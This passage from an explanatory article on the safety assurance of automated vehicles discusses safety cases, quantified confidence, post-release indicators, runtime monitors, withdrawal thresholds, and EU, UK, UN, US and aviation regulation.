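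They propose three tools to keep such cases current. The first helps developers build a case and updates it with new test results, the second helps authorities check it, and the third is a public-sector registry that stores approved versions. After an accident, an investigator could use the registry to see which claims the developer had made beforehand. But none of these tools can supply a missing threshold or show whether a test was representative.

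### Can confidence in the argument be a number?

Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a subjective probability. Engineers can then use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much more testing the system needs, which they could not do if they knew only that the argument was "convincing".

The difficulty is getting from confidence in each claim to confidence in the whole safety case. Suppose the shuttle's safety case depends on several claims, all of which must be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each.

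| Number of claims | All true or all false together | Independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 75% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |

The result depends mostly on how the doubts are related, which reviewers seldom know. The two rows could describe the same argument, if one author divides it into five broad claims and another into twenty narrow ones. Reviewers who habitually gave every claim 95% would then calculate much lower confidence in the more carefully written version.

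Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, reviewed the published methods of calculating confidence in 2017 and showed that these methods can produce implausible results. They also found that the inventors usually gave an example with a plausible answer instead of testing whether the method works. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic. In many situations, they expect reviewers to deal with the defeaters until none leaves significant doubt, and then to describe their confidence simply as adequate.

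The word "adequate" does not remove the problem, since two reviewers may use it for very different levels of doubt. Numbers are most useful for the parts of the case that have a statistical basis, such as a miss rate with its upper limit. For the rest, reviewers can test how much the decision depends on their doubts. If the town would admit the shuttle at either 80% or 99% confidence in its list of hazards, reviewers don't need to agree on a figure. If the decision changes at 97%, the case is too fragile to rely on, because no reviewer can tell 96% confidence from 98%.

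### What does "safe enough" require?

Participants in one session of the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar discussed how to define "safe enough" for an automated vehicle. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that no broadly accepted quantitative measure exists and that a statistical average will probably not suffice. An average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, negligent driving in individual incidents, and specific hazards that the developer knows about and has not fixed. The participants thought that deciding on quantitative evidence alone might be impractical before release, because the predictions are so uncertain.

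They also wanted the decision to take into account the size of that uncertainty. Suppose one version of the shuttle is certain to have a rate of one pedestrian struck per 10 million hours. Another has a 95% chance of a rate of one per 20 million hours and a 5% chance of one per million. Their expected rates are almost the same, but in a fleet of 1,000, the second version has a 1-in-20 chance of hitting an average of 4 people a year instead of the permitted 0.4. The town could reasonably choose the first version, or collect more data before admitting the second.

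Testing a comprehensive set of scenarios would reduce the uncertainty, but the participants noted that there is no standard set to check completeness against. The open problems they listed included concrete criteria for release and for continued operation, a scale for system maturity, a safety measure that is accurate and understandable to the public, and the need to withstand political or commercial decisions that run counter to safety. Publishing the threshold before the town sees the test results offers some protection against such decisions, because anyone can then see if the town changes it.

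### Measuring after release

Release does not end the assessment. Service data show whether the assumptions in the safety case were true, and engineers use safety performance indicators to check them. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a claim, with a limit beyond which the claim is in doubt. For a fleet of 1,000 illustrative shuttles that runs 4 million hours a year, the error budget provides several:

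| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Expected in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steps out once per 100 hours | Demands in the vehicles' records | 40,000 |
| The detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 of them | Misses that the separate distance sensor reveals | At most 4 |
| Other protections prevent nine collisions in ten | Collisions as a share of misses | One in ten |

The distance sensor will not reveal people it also misses, so the operator needs occasional checks with roadside cameras as well. The Dagstuhl participants pointed out that indicators can also be correlated. A week of heavy rain might raise all three at once without any change in the software.

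Runtime monitors work faster because they check the system while it is driving and can make it respond. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes two that work together and reports trials of both in real vehicles. One, the function monitor, compares the lists of objects that several different AI models produce for the same scene. The system excludes a model that deviates too far from the others, and the limits on deviation come from an analysis of the vehicle's hazards.

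The other, the anomaly monitor, checks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the vehicle switches to a simpler detector that doesn't use AI. This detector groups lidar points into clusters and matches them to shapes, such as a rectangle for a car and a cylinder for a pedestrian. If that is not enough, the vehicle slows down, stops or alerts a remote operator.

Comparing several models does not help if they all miss the same person, and different detectors tend to miss the same people in rain after dark. A fixed shape such as the cylinder is predictable, but it may not fit a person who is in a wheelchair or pushing a bicycle. A developer should therefore measure the fallback's miss rate separately, in the unfamiliar scenes where the vehicle will use it.

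Both monitors also save the sensor data whenever they raise an alarm, which gives developers examples of weaknesses to correct. Recording everything would be impractical because one test vehicle's sensors produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, according to Aslam and colleagues. At that rate, a single shuttle would produce 2.7 million gigabytes a year. But if the vehicle saves data only after an alarm, it keeps no record of scenes in which both the system and the monitors failed, so it should also save a random sample.

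### What should trigger withdrawal?

An operator can set thresholds in advance at which it must restrict or stop the service. Suppose the shuttle operator agrees to stop after ten misses in a calendar year. If the detector's miss rate is exactly at its limit, it will average 4 misses a year and reach ten in less than 1% of years. If a bad update makes the detector ten times worse, it will reach ten misses in about three months, by which time one person will have been struck on average.

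A limit of two struck pedestrians would perform worse than a limit on misses. With a detector exactly at its own limit, the fleet would strike at least two pedestrians in about 6% of years, and after the bad update it would take about six months to strike two. Misses are more frequent than collisions, so they give an earlier and more reliable warning if the operator can detect them.

Some events should trigger action without any calculation of rates. Cruise lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after its car dragged a pedestrian, though Bloomfield and Rushby say the company's poor initial response probably contributed to the harsh reaction. A single crash is little evidence of a fleet's average crash rate, but it can reveal a specific defect, in this case that the car moved on with a person underneath it. The Dagstuhl participants wanted manufacturers to fix any such hazard they identify,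 whatever the average is.

The operator need not withdraw the whole service. If the shuttle's misses cluster in heavy rain after dark, the operator can suspend only those trips or lower the speed. The conditions for resuming should also be set in advance. Otherwise, an operator under financial pressure may accept a month without incidents as proof that the fault has gone.

### What does the law require?

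Laws differ in who has to supply the number. The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Rules | Status | Who sets the required level? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | The maker declares the accuracy; "appropriate" is a matter of judgement |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | In force, amended in March 2026 | The maker, with an indicative fatality rate as guidance |
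| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 | The regulation, for particular manoeuvres but not for crashes overall |
| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027 | Judgement, by comparison with "careful and competent" drivers |
| US federal vehicle law | No approval before sale | Nobody, for driving ability as a whole |
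| European aviation rules | Guidance on machine learning since 2021, detailed proposals in November 2025 | The rules for the aircraft system; the applicant for the trained component |

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). In the instructions, the maker must state the levels of accuracy and the metrics used. The article does not require a figure for robustness or resistance to attack, although it lists poisoned training data and deliberately misleading inputs among the threats. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) see a gap between the legal terms and those of machine-learning research, and offer their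 analysis to help the people who write the standards.

Under this article, the maker of a surgical robot might declare that its software for finding blood vessels is 98.9% accurate. As the shuttle's detector showed, software with such a high accuracy can still have a high miss rate. The article calls for the "relevant" measures, so an authority would have grounds to demand the miss rate as well, but the article sets no limit.

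The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

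Article 15 does not apply directly to most driverless machines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the EU's vehicle-approval regulations in Section B, along with laws on aircraft and trains, and under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* only a few provisions of the Act cover products in that section. The Omnibus moved machinery, including factory robots, to the same section. The European Parliament and Council expect the separate laws for these products to adopt corresponding requirements in due course. The Commission must write the requirements for machinery so that they apply by 2 August 2028. It must also take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts new aviation rules on AI safety components.

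The Omnibus also narrows safety functions to those the maker intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that stops a warehouse robot to avoid hitting people would count, but software that only finds the robot's quickest route would not.

**EU vehicle approval.** A driverless shuttle would instead come under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which requires the maker to set acceptance criteria and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The indicative figure usually quoted from it is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, but makers may justify other criteria. The American rate that Kalra and Paddock used equals about 2.7 deaths in 10 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour.

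No manufacturer can drive far enough before approval to demonstrate that a vehicle meets the EU's indicative fatality rate, so the rate can only be the top claim of a safety case. Because the rate covers only deaths, a vehicle could also meet it and still injure many people or put most of the risk on pedestrians.

The approval tests can provide only part of the evidence. The European Transport Safety Council criticised the draft because its tests mainly examined how automated vehicles behave towards other vehicles, which the Council considered insufficient for towns with pedestrians and cyclists. In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) amended the regulation, including its provisions on automated parking. It explained that further requirements and selected test scenarios were needed before manufacturers could get approval for unlimited numbers of self-parking vehicles.

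UN Regulation 157 sets distances, reaction times and braking rates for its model drivers, but covers only lane-keeping systems. The UN's vehicle forum has been preparing a regulation for automated driving systems in general, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, tests, monitoring in service and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

Britain's Act requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. "Careful and competent" is a stricter standard than the average driver, but it is harder to quantify because, as with Waymo's attentive driver, nobody can calculate such a driver's crash rate. Assessors can compare a vehicle's behaviour with that of a model driver in particular situations, but an overall comparison will need judgement.

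The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps the failure rates that already apply to aircraft systems and asks applicants to derive a trained component's performance requirements from them. Its 2024 guidance also asks for numerical limits on how much worse the component may perform on new data than in training. The guidance covers AI that assists a crew or works with one, but not AI that makes decisions without human oversight, for which this field's methods are weakest.

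In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards set many numerical requirements for brakes, lights and other equipment, but none for how often a vehicle may fail to recognise a pedestrian. Some states, such as California, also require permits. Once vehicles are on the road, the federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate a defect and seek a recall, as it did when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. This approach relies on good measurement after release, but crash reports without mileage cannot show whether a fleet's crash rate is rising or the fleet is driving more.
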